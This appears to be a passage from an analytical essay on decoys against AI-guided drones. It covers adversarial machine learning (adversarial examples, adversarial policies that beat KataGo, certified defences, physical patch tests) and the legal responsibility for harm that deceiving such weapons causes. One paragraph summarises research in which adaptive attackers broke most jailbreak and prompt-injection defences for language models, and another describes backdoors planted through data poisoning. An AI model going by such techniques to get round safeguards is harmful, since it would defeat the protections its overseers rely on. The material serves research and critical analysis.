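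Cost is one reason to expect inflatables to make up a limited share of the enemy's dummies. Suppose a plywood dummy costs $500 and an inflatable one $5,000, the enemy has $100,000 to spend, and every dummy attracts one drone. Against drones hardened for plywood, the enemy can buy 200 plywood dummies and waste 10 drones, or buy 20 inflatables and waste 8, so he has no reason to switch to inflatables. If the engineers had hardened the drones moderately against both types, 200 plywood dummies would have wasted 40. Measured by drones wasted, hardening against plywood alone is the minimax choice as long as an inflatable costs more than twice as much as a plywood dummy.

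Habit can also make an enemy's choice easier to predict. His crews know how to build plywood dummies, and he may have a warehouse full of them. An army can also watch what he buys. *Outthinking the Terrorists*, a book chapter on counterterrorism decisions, describes both software that searches intelligence reports for signs of what is happening and the older method of asking experts for probabilities.

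The accuracy of such estimates is disputed. Brown and Cox cite a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders slightly worse than chance. Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, his best volunteers did much better than chance on political questions, though mostly over periods of months. That is about long enough for planning a drone's software updates, but far too short for planning a weapon that will take ten years to build.

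*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox's 2011 reply to Ezell, also warns about forecasts that rely on habit. A Pentagon research programme for predicting international crises had set a target of 80% accuracy. Its evaluators found that a crude model could come close by using a few facts, such as population and terrain, and assuming that whatever had been happening would continue. But that assumption would miss every conflict that began or ended. Similarly, a forecast that next week's dummies will be like last week's will be right most weeks but wrong in the week when the enemy switches.

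### Between a forecast and a game

Few of the critics wanted to abandon probabilities altogether. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) assign probabilities to outcomes nobody decides, such as whether an attack goes as planned, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does, but they model the attacker's moves as decisions. Applied to the dummies, this approach would assign a probability to wind tearing an inflatable loose and derive the enemy's choice of dummy from what the enemy wants.

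That still requires the army to know what the enemy wants and can do. Game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's aims and options. Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua apply to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, drops this assumption. The defender models the attacker's decision, puts probabilities on the parts he is unsure about, and works out the attacker's best response in each case. This gives a probability for each of the attacker's choices.

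Suppose the army knows that the enemy would switch if he could get enough inflatables, and puts the chance that he can at 20%. If it hardens the drone against plywood alone, the expected failure rate is 0.8 × 8.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 14.8%, which is lower than the other design's 20%. The two designs have the same expected failure rate when the chance of a complete switch is about 37%. The 20% chance of a switch is still a judgement that may be badly wrong, but it concerns the enemy's supplies, which intelligence officers can investigate, and not his state of mind.

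### Which enemy suits which method

A fixed forecast is sound when the enemy can't see how the weapon behaves, can't afford to change or can't change in time. On the first night of a war, the enemy has to use the dummies he has already built and may know little about the drone. Later, timing matters more. If the army issues new software every ten weeks, hardening against plywood alone gives the lower average as long as the enemy needs more than about six and a half weeks to switch. Russian jamming took about six weeks to ruin the accuracy of the Excalibur shell.

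Forecasts are also fine for decisions that the enemy won't react to. An army can use last year's figures to work out how many spare drones to order, because the size of the order doesn't make one dummy more attractive than another.

A best-response model is worth building when the army knows the enemy's aims and costs fairly well and the enemy can see the results of his tricks. It can go wrong if he is poorer, slower or angrier than the model assumes. Minimax requires less knowledge of him, so it is safer when the army can list his options but can't say which he will prefer. But the 20% limit no longer holds if he uses a trick missing from the list, such as towing a wrecked troop carrier into a field, and it fools the drone 60% of the time.

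Whether an army should rely on a forecast of the enemy's choice also depends on the stakes. It can reasonably rely on one about dummies in empty fields, since it would lose only drones if the forecast were wrong. The stakes are higher with covered trucks, so the army should either harden the drone as if the enemy will use them or keep the drone off the road.

All of these methods use the failure rates of 5%, 20% and 40%. These rates are assumed in the example, but an army would have to measure them by testing the drone against dummies.

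## How machine-learning systems perform when someone attacks them

Researchers have published attacks on many machine-learning systems, from image classifiers to programs that play board games. The experiments have mostly failed to show that systems with excellent average performance also hold up under attack, as anyone who wants to certify weapons the way cars are certified would hope. They have also mostly failed to provide the mathematical guarantee that a security engineer would like, one that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

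### Random errors and nearby errors

A classifier that labels thousands of pictures correctly can get one wrong after a change that people can hardly see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these adversarial examples follow from the ordinary mistakes the same classifier makes on grainy pictures.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour at each point, here running from 0 to 1. To add random noise of size *s*, the researchers shift every number by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Suppose the classifier gets a share *m* of the noisy copies of one picture wrong, and *m* is below one half. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. For at least half of the noisy copies, the nearest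 picture that the classifier gets wrong is then no farther away than

*s* × *z*(1 − *m*)

where *z*(*q*) is the normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *q* of the curve below it. This follows from a theorem in geometry and holds for any classifier, however its makers built or trained it. The next table gives the limit for noise of size 0.1, along with the number of failure-free trials a tester would need to claim each error rate with 95% confidence.

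| Error rate in noise | Failure-free trials needed | Nearest error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.48 |

Cutting the classifier's error rate ten-thousandfold therefore only about doubles the upper limit on how much an attacker who can alter the picture freely has to change it, even though the cut is an enormous improvement by the standards of reliability testing.

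An attacker can cause a mistake with a much smaller change than random noise needs, because noise spreads its change over every number in the picture. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, are 32 points wide and 32 high in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Noise of size 0.1 moves such a picture a total distance of about 5.5, but almost none of that movement is in the one direction that leads to a mistake. An attacker puts the whole change into that direction. If the system gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, a typical noisy copy is within 0.23 of a picture it gets wrong, which is less than a twentieth of the distance the noise moved it.

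The theorem gives only the maximum distance to the nearest error, which could be closer. Ford and colleagues tested five classifiers by making 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and running a program to search for the error nearest each copy. The distances it found were close to the maximum, so these classifiers were already about as hard to attack as their error rates in noise allowed. Their makers could move the errors farther away only by reducing the error rate in noise.

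This gives safety and security engineering some common ground. Training a classifier on adversarial examples also made it better with many kinds of degraded picture, and training it on noisy pictures made it somewhat harder to attack. But the gains did not extend to fog and some other kinds of degradation. With the most severe loss of contrast, a classifier trained on adversarial examples got 55% of pictures right, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Training on noise cut another classifier's accuracy in fog from 60% to 54%. An army that hardened its drone's recogniser in this way could therefore hit more civilian trucks in fog.

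Ford and colleagues also found an unintended failure. One classifier got 57% of a set of very noisy pictures right, but only 10% when the same pictures were saved as compressed files, though people can hardly tell the two versions apart. If engineers test a recogniser on raw pictures and the drone compresses its video before analysing it, the test score may be a poor guide to how well the recogniser works on the drone.

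### Champions that lose to a trick

The board game Go should be a favourable case for the idea that good average performance protects a system against attack. The best programs play far better than any human, each player has a limited set of legal moves, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to beat KataGo by playing only against a frozen copy of it. The second program could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position but had no access to the network's weights. Training it took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

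The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo plays better the more positions it examines before each move, and this helped against the attacking program, but not enough. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes over an hour per move on expensive home equipment, it still lost 72% of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack by studying the program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without any help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a start that would make a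 human professional almost certain to win.

People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The drone's 3,000 trials similarly missed the tarpaulins.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. By the following May, the old attacker won none of 50 games against an improved version, even when that version examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved version, and it won 47% of games against that version at a much stronger setting, using a slightly different form of the trick.

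Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more extensive defences would do better in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first defence was KataGo's continued training on examples of the trick. For the second, they ran their own arms race, in which KataGo learned to beat an attacker, a new attacker learned to beat the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. For the third, they built a strong Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual type. They trained new attackers against each defence.

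| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trick, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the trick, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new attack that doesn't involve rings of stones, and training that attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The other attacks were all variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that people see little difference between these variations and find them equally easy to defend against, while the programs apparently had to learn each one separately.

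The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. After the nine rounds, one attacker trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computing won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training the attacker behind the 42% in the table took 26% of KataGo's computing. Putting a faster computer on every drone might likewise make the enemy work harder, though a drone can't spend an hour analysing each truck.

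Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing. In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat its latest attacker more than 95% of the time. An army can therefore expect to succeed in retraining its drone to ignore covered trucks, but that success predicts little about how the drone will cope with whatever the enemy puts on the trucks next. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender, so an army running such an arms race in its own laboratory should expect to spend most of the money on the red team.

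The comparison with weapons is limited because the attackers in these experiments could practise as often as they liked against a copy of their opponent that stayed the same. An enemy without a captured drone gets a few observations a day, and a drone whose software changes often gives him less time to use them. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep adapting while someone is trying to break them. Armies find this difficult partly because of how they are organised. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in defence, where armies buy equipment over decades while the software inside has to change within days or hours.

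### When the attacker goes second

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often against existing attacks. By 2019 they had published hundreds of defences for image classifiers, but Ford and colleagues knew of only one whose claimed strength an outside group had confirmed.

Many of the defences failed because they only disrupted the calculation that attack programs usually rely on, which finds the small change to a picture that would do the most harm. The classifier made as many mistakes as before, but standard attack programs could no longer find them, so the defence looked strong until someone wrote a better attack. Ford and colleagues tested several of these defences on pictures with random noise and found no improvement there either. A weapons tester could run this check in an afternoon, since it needs no attacker.

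*The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025, tested 12 defences for language models, the systems behind chatbots. The defences were meant to stop people from talking a model into breaking its rules or from hiding instructions in text it reads. The original tests of most of these defences had found that almost no attacks succeeded. When human and automated attackers could study each defence and adapt to it, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with over 500 participants, people defeated every defence they faced.

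Much of the difference comes from who moves last. A defender who tests before publishing has faced only past attacks, whereas the attackers in this study knew what they had to get around. An enemy in a war also moves last, because he can adapt to a drone once the army has fielded it. Language models are an easier target than a drone in one respect, since an attacker can easily try thousands of messages, but the same concern about testing applies to both. If the drone's makers report that painted panels fool it only 5% of the time, the buyer should ask whether the people who designed the panels knew how the drone had been hardened.

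Researchers have begun to let both attackers and defenders adapt in tests of robots. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes experiments in which AI coding agents attacked and defended robot software in simulation. One robot was a car driving 60 metres along a clear road, and the other was a humanoid walking three metres on flat ground. Five attackers faced one defender in each of eight generations, and both sides revised their work as the generations went on. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid experiment, the attackers shifted towards targeting the new defence itself.

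Smoke that sets off the drone's visibility sensor would be an attack of this kind. The evidence is thin, since the researchers ran each experiment only once and in simple surroundings. But the method would suit testing a weapon, because it records how the two sides respond to each other, which a single round of tests cannot do.

### What a mathematical guarantee covers

A guarantee of robustness would end the arms race between attackers and defenders, at least for the attacks it covers. The best-known way to get one is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019 in a form that works with any classifier.

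Instead of labelling a picture once, the system makes many noisy copies, labels each, and returns the label that wins the most votes. If the winning label would get at least a share *p* of the votes, and *p* is more than one half, then the vote gives the same answer for every picture within a distance of

*R* = *s* × *z*(*p*)

Moving the picture a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. When that distance is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the votes can't change much. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to show that an ordinary classifier's nearest error can be no further than a certain distance away. Here it helps the defender, because it gives a distance within which the vote's answer can't change.

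With noise of size 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The true share of votes can't be known exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the system can guarantee a distance of about 0.62 with 99.9% confidence. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the distance rises only to about 0.95, so a hundred times as much computing increases it by about half.

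In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a change of 0.58 spread evenly over all the color values would alter each by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white would change the picture by 1.73, three times the guaranteed distance. Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct answer against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large standard collection. That was a considerable achievement, but the guarantee covers only attackers who make tiny changes to the numbers in a file.

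Suppose a tarpaulin fills 50 by 50 points of the drone's picture and changes each of the 7,500 numbers in that area by 0.3. The total change is 0.3 × √7,500, or about 26. That is some 45 times the guaranteed distance, so the guarantee does not cover the picture.

The guarantee may even appear to endorse an error. If the recogniser labels nearly all the noisy copies of a covered farm truck as troop carriers, the vote returns "troop carrier" and the formula correctly certifies that no tiny change would alter the answer, but the drone then hits the farmer. The guarantee covers only whether the answer is stable, so someone still has to check that it is right. A new kind of dummy causes the same problem, because a guarantee around pictures of real carriers doesn't cover a picture of an object that nobody has photographed before.

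Other guarantees cover attacks closer to what an enemy would do on a road. In 2022 Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published PatchCleanser, a defence against an attacker who can put any pattern on one limited part of the picture. The system covers different parts of the picture in turn with a blank mask and compares the answers. Given a limit on the pattern's size, it arranges the masks so that at least one hides the pattern completely. On ImageNet it guaranteed the correct answer for about 62% of pictures against a square covering 2% of the picture, wherever the attacker placed it and whatever it looked like.

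This guarantee would be useful against small painted panels, because the enemy gains nothing by computing a cleverer pattern. Its weakness is the size limit. If a truck fills a tenth of the picture, the guarantee covers a panel up to a fifth of the truck's size. The enemy can fit a bigger panel, or several, and a tarpaulin over the load hides most of the truck from above. A mask large enough to hide the tarpaulin would leave the drone little of the truck to recognise.

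In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop theory, defences and ways of testing those defences against many kinds of attack. Researchers in the programme built Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions. DARPA said in 2024 that it was passing the programme's results to the Pentagon's AI office. A common way of testing may be more useful to a weapons buyer than a guarantee that covers only tiny changes, since a maker who tests his own drone can choose the attacks it faces.

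### Patterns on a Jeep

Most of these attacks were carried out entirely on a computer. An attack painted on a vehicle has to work despite sunlight, dust, a moving camera and a long distance. At RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much less effective attacks become under physical conditions. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* concludes that such attacks threaten American military systems less than academic research suggests.

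Researchers designed printed patterns to stop three detection programs from finding a Jeep, with full knowledge of each program. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as they drove it around a remote property with patches of desert and dense foliage. When they inserted the patterns into the pictures by computer, the programs detected almost nothing. When they printed the patterns and fixed them to the Jeep, the patterns had some effect at lower heights, and in one case a program marked the Jeep as two separate objects at 100 feet. Above roughly 100 feet, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer make them out.

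The test could have overstated or understated how well such patterns work. The programs weren't trained to recognise a Jeep, two of them weren't designed for desert, and one often labelled the vehicle as a building even without a pattern. The patterns might have less effect on a better detector, but a team with a larger budget might also design better patterns. In 2022, Du and colleagues reported that printed patterns on and around real cars in Australia made a program that detects cars from above considerably less effective.

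Zhang and colleagues add that an enemy hiding a moving vehicle has to succeed in nearly every frame of a video. If the pattern works in 99% of frames, a camera that takes 30 frames a second will still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to follow it. This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but consecutive frames look almost identical. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, so the detections may come in clusters with long gaps between them.

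The researchers studied only how to hide an object and left decoys, which make a program find something that isn't there, for later work. The farmer's risk comes from such false detections. They are also easier for the enemy to cause in one way, since hiding a carrier must work in almost every frame, while a drone that fires as soon as it recognises a target needs to be wrong only once. If the recogniser had a 1% chance of mistaking a farm truck for a troop carrier in each of 100 independent pictures, it would have a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once. Makers can reduce this risk by requiring the recogniser to give the same answer for several seconds before the drone attacks, but a tarpaulin that fools it every time would still pass that check.

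### Simple tricks

RAND's results on crude methods are more worrying. The team also attacked software that identifies speakers from recordings of their voices. Before the attacks, it was right 82% of the time on average. A sophisticated attack, which adds faint static computed to mislead the software, reduced that to 70%. Lowering the recording's sampling rate, a simple step that listeners may not notice, reduced it to 32%.

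Scharre, who warned about autonomous weapons failing together, describes a similar failure in machine vision in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA engineers spent several days training a robot to detect people by having US Marines walk around it. They then asked eight Marines to approach the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A person watching would have spotted all of them immediately. The Marines knew nothing about the software beyond what they had seen, and they did not need to compute a pattern to fool it.

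One demonstration isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and engineers could have retrained the robot on boxes and fir trees the following week. But the Marines, like the man with the tarpaulins, chose something that the training pictures lacked. Simple tricks of this kind don't depend on fine detail, so they are also less likely to stop working at a distance. A pattern that the camera can't make out at 200 feet has no effect there, but a green tarpaulin remains recognizable for as long as the drone can see the truck.

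### Range, sensors and access

Unlike the systems in most experiments, a weapon in the field is protected by distance, extra sensors, and the enemy's ignorance of how it works. The evidence suggests that distance helps most against computed patterns, and that the enemy's ignorance helps less than one might expect.

The distance at which a pattern works depends on the camera. RAND's patterns failed when too few pixels fell on them, so a camera that resolves four times as much detail would make the same pattern visible at about 400 feet. Armies buy better cameras so that their drones can tell trucks apart from farther away, but these cameras also make it easier for the enemy's pattern to work. Zhang and colleagues recommend analysing each picture at several scales, because a pattern that works at one scale is very unlikely to work at all of them. They also expect that an enemy would need patterns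 the size of football fields against surveillance aircraft at great heights. An attack drone, however, closes in on its target. If it flies at 100 feet a second, it spends only its last second within 100 feet of the target, so whether a painted panel matters depends on whether the drone chooses its target before or during that second.

RAND tested how much a small picture classifier is protected when an attacker knows little about it. The classifier was right 73% of the time before it was attacked. An attacker who knew everything about it reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and who built a substitute from his own pictures, reduced it to 18%. When the researchers blurred the attacker's pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy was 20%. An enemy who has never captured a drone can therefore do most of the damage possible with a perfect copy,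 provided that he can build a reasonable imitation. The test used tiny pictures and a simple program, and the attacker altered the image files directly, so the result should not be read as a forecast for a real weapon.

The same experiments tested ways to recover from a leak. An army could train several classifiers on separate parts of its data, field one and keep the others in reserve, which would be the nearest thing to the changeable key that Kerckhoffs wanted. But each classifier then learns from fewer pictures. Three classifiers that each had a third of the data kept only 10% to 12% accuracy under the attack by an ignorant enemy, compared with 18% for one trained on all of it. Scrambling each picture in a secret way before the classifier saw it made attacks much less effective, but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20%. The drone would then make more mistakes in everyday use in return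 for protection when the enemy attacks.

Extra sensors help most when a trick works on only one of them. A printed pattern that confuses a camera does nothing to a radar. Radar can be fooled in other ways, however. RAND added the simulated reflection of a small metal reflector to the centre of vehicles in radar pictures, which cut a detection program's score from 57% to 32%. The score combines finding a vehicle with naming its type. Retraining the program brought its score back to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and any reflector makes a bright spot that could attract a human's attention.

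Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues examined a crash in Arizona in March 2018, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner. By their account, two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. A system that kept the record could have predicted that she would cross the car's path.

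A drone's extra sensors are probably least able to expose tricks that use a real vehicle. A plywood dummy may look right to a camera, but it has no warm engine and reflects radar differently from steel, so a heat sensor or a radar could expose it. A farm truck under a tarpaulin has an engine, wheels and a lot of metal, so all the sensors would detect a vehicle, and the drone would still have to work out which kind. Extra sensors are therefore better at keeping drones from attacking dummies than at keeping them from attacking farmers.

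Military writers disagree about how seriously to take these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), argues that armed forces have underestimated the threat, because it is hard to predict when an attack could occur or how the system would respond. RAND's researchers argue that the academic literature exaggerates it. Both can be right, since RAND's conclusion is about computed patterns that hide vehicles from a distance, while JAPCC's concern about unpredictability applies to every kind of trick. *Attacking and Deceiving Military AI Systems* (2023), from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, also takes the attacks seriously but doubts that an enemy could easily carry them out in real operations.

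RAND's researchers found a precedent in the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, where each side kept defeating the other's devices and the advantage went to whoever reacted faster. They estimate that an army could develop a fix for an attack within days or weeks and load new software in hours. Such a fix involves training the recogniser against one known trick, which was also easy in the Go experiments. The time needed to notice the attack is much less certain, because it depends on "luck and spot check frequency, or statistical alerts".

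DARPA has moved towards testing whole systems. In 2025 it began Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to create a red team that attacks AI-enabled military systems, including ground and air vehicles, under realistic conditions. The team is meant to combine physical tricks, electronic warfare and cyber attacks with attacks on the AI itself. This is closer to what the drone would face than a laboratory test is, because an enemy can attack any part of the weapon.

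Once a red team has chosen a trick, measuring how often it works doesn't take many flights. Suppose the army wants to know whether inflatable dummies fool the drone 5% of the time or 40%. It can fly the drone past inflatables 30 times and conclude 40% if the drone attacks at least six times, or 5% if it attacks fewer. If either rate is correct, the chance of picking the wrong one is less than 1%. Each new kind of dummy would need its own 30 passes.

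## Who answers for harm that the enemy has provoked

Thirty passes for each kind of dummy cost little, but a thorough search for tricks is expensive, and an army might ask why it should pay to prevent harm that the enemy provokes. If a painted panel draws the drone to a farm truck, the drone's owner needs less assurance against such panels when the enemy is legally responsible for the harm than when the owner remains responsible.

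In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a way to decide who answers for such harm. The title refers to a soldier who is about to put on sunglasses with a pattern that misleads the enemy's software and wonders whether wearing them makes him an attacker.

### Why each side can deny being the attacker

Additional Protocol I puts its strictest duties on whoever carries out an "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Article 57(2) requires attackers to verify targets and limit civilian harm. A party taking some other kind of military action must still distinguish between civilians and combatants (Article 48), take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57(1)) and do what is feasible to protect the civilians under its own control (Article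 58), but it doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

Lawyers mostly agree that if smoke makes a laser-guided bomb miss, the attacker is still the side that dropped it, and that if a hacker seizes a drone and uses it to shoot people, the attacker is the hacker. Tricks that exploit machine learning fall between these cases. A man who fixes a painted panel to a truck to mislead a drone never touches the drone, but he partly decides what it hits. The panel isn't violent, but using it may still count as an attack. Computer code isn't violent either, and lawyers widely accept that a cyber operation is an attack if the people who launch it can expect it to kill, injure or destroy. The drone's owner may be unable to see the pattern that misled it. Kwik fears that each side will call the other the attacker and that neither will check for civilians.

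Kwik also considers poisoning, or tampering with the data used to train a system. Developers who gather pictures from the internet, or pay outsiders to label them, give strangers a chance to do this, and he notes that even the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones. The most sophisticated form is a backdoor, which teaches the system to respond in a particular way to a trigger that only the enemy knows. A drone with a backdoor could therefore pass every ordinary trial. In one experiment, researchers made a program that recognises digits answer "8" whenever they added a single pixel to the corner of the picture.

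### What the enemy intends and what he can foresee

Kwik's test sorts tricks by what the enemy wants from them, and then asks what harm he intends or can reasonably foresee.

| What the enemy wants the weapon to do | Is the trick an attack by the enemy? |
|---|---|
| Hit its owner's own forces | Yes |
| Hit civilians | Yes |
| Waste its fire on anything but his forces | Yes, if he can reasonably foresee the harm |
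| Make more mistakes of any kind | Yes, if he can reasonably foresee the harm |
| Overlook his forces | Usually not |

When the answer is yes, the enemy owes an attacker's duties for whatever the weapon does as a result of the trick.

Kwik adapted this from the Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that a group of experts published in 2020. Under its Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon takes on responsibility according to how much control he has and for how long. If the enemy interferes only partially, the experts would treat him as the attacker if he steers the weapon towards targets of his choice, or if he means it to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees that it will become indiscriminate, he may breach the lighter duties, but the attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's owner.

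Kwik thinks foreseeing the harm should be enough to make the enemy responsible for it. Even a careful owner often can't detect the pattern before the weapon goes wrong, so the enemy may be the only one who could protect the civilians. William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, takes a narrower view. He uses "parry" to mean turning a weapon away from its target without choosing where it goes, and he doesn't think a parry makes anyone an attacker.

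It is hard to say how certain harm must be before it counts as foreseeable. Suppose the enemy poisons the drone's training data so that the drone attacks more readily, but the army won't use the drone for a month and will then choose where to use it. Kwik thinks this harm is too remote for the enemy to weigh. A backdoor is most likely to count as an attack, because the enemy chooses when it takes effect.

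### A decoy draws the drone onto empty ground

An enemy who puts a dummy troop carrier in an empty field wants a drone to waste its warhead on it. Under Kwik's test, this is an attack only if the enemy can foresee harm, and there is none to foresee here. The dummy is a lawful ruse under Article 37. Article 51(7), which forbids using civilians to shield military objectives, doesn't apply where there are no civilians, and the enemy hasn't endangered anyone he must protect under Article 58. The drone's owner therefore has no legal complaint about losing it.

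A dummy beside a farmhouse is a different case, even if the enemy's purpose is the same, because he can foresee that the blast will reach the family inside. On Kwik's test he therefore owes the family an attacker's precautions. He is probably also breaching Article 58, because he could have put the dummy elsewhere. The weapon's owner still has to look for the family before he strikes. If he knows that half the troop carriers in the area are dummies, he must also halve the military gain he expects when he weighs it against the danger to the family.

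Kwik gives an example of this indifference to what a weapon hits. During the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably didn't want English homes destroyed, but they wanted the bombs to miss the real targets.

### A deceived weapon veers off and kills bystanders

Maxime Nijs of Ghent University examines a similar case in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026), a post on West Point's Articles of War blog. One state sends satellite-guided drones against another's military headquarters. The defenders jam the satellite signal, and a drone veers into an apartment building.

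In Nijs's view, the state that launched the drones hasn't directed an attack at civilians, because legally, what matters is its decision at launch, not where the drones landed. He considers the jamming an attack on the drones, because the defenders could foresee that they would crash. Jamming is a lawful ruse in principle, but because it is also an attack, the defenders must weigh the risk to residents and use other air defences if those are available and would endanger fewer people.

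Two months later, in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), Boothby welcomed a new research project by Kwik on defences against military AI but remained unconvinced. He argued that mere deflection is hard to call an attack, because the violence still comes from the side that fired. He called his thoughts preliminary and expected many cases between deflection and full control to be difficult.

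The disagreement affects what the owner has to take into account. Nijs treats the jamming as the defenders' attack, so he concludes that the owner can leave the deaths it causes out of his weighing of civilian harm, just as he could leave out harm from the debris of a drone that the defenders shot down. But the owner has to count known jamming when he estimates the military gain. When Russian jamming ruined the Excalibur shell's accuracy in Ukraine, the expected gain from each shell fell by about nine-tenths, so less civilian harm could be justified.

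This is generous to the owner, who could know that most of his shells will land elsewhere and still not count the people they hit. Nijs limits this leniency by requiring feasible protection against known jamming, such as a second navigation system. He adds that an owner who neglects such protection might be launching an indiscriminate attack.

In March 2026, and again on 7 May, Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states, and observers widely blamed Russian jamming or false satellite signals. One drone damaged tanks at an oil storage site in Latvia, and another hit a power station chimney in Estonia. According to Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States*, Russia violated those countries' sovereignty whether or not it meant to divert the drones, and even if a drone's own AI mistook the Latvian site for a Russian one. Under the law of neutrality, it matters whether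 the harm was foreseeable, and the March incidents should have alerted Russia to the danger before May. These rules protect neutral states and don't settle who owes what to civilians on a battlefield, but the incidents show how a first accident can make the next one foreseeable.

### A farm truck made to look like a target

In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik imagines a vendor who hands out toy turtles at a market in an occupied town. A pattern on the shells makes the occupier's automatic sentry guns mistake the toys for rifles, and the guns kill dozens of people on their way home. The toy is based on one that MIT researchers made in 2017, which Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty.

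Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians using the occupier's guns, and possibly a war crime. By the same test, an enemy who gives away tarpaulins so that drones will kill farmers is attacking the farmers. If he only wants the drones to miss his troop carriers and doesn't care what they hit, he can still foresee the deaths.

However, it may matter whose farmers they are. *Scenario 27* of the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of legal analyses hosted by the cyber defence centre CCDCOE, considers a state that hacks an incoming missile and steers it into one of its own neighbourhoods. It concludes that this isn't an "attack" in the Protocol's sense, because the violence isn't directed against the adversary. On that view, the turtles are an attack because the occupier controls the town. But the enemy doesn't commit an attack by giving the tarpaulins to farmers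 on his own side of the front, even if he wants them dead.

Nijs avoids this problem by treating the adversary's drones as the target of the jamming. That is less convincing for one-way drones, which were going to destroy themselves anyway, and the drones in his example were one-way.

The enemy with the tarpaulins would still be breaking the law. Article 58 requires him to protect civilians under his control, and Cyber Law Toolkit concludes that steering a weapon at one's own people also violates their right to life. Article 51(7), on human shields, fits less closely because the truck attracts fire instead of deterring it, but the article also mentions using civilians to "favour or impede military operations". Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which means claiming a protection one doesn't have, so it doesn't cover using a tarpaulin to take away the farmer's protection.

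None of these rules requires the enemy to carry out an attacker's checks. If the Toolkit is right, only the drone's owner owes those farmers the duties in Article 57(2). Under Article 51(8), the enemy's violations do not excuse him from those duties.

### An intruder takes control

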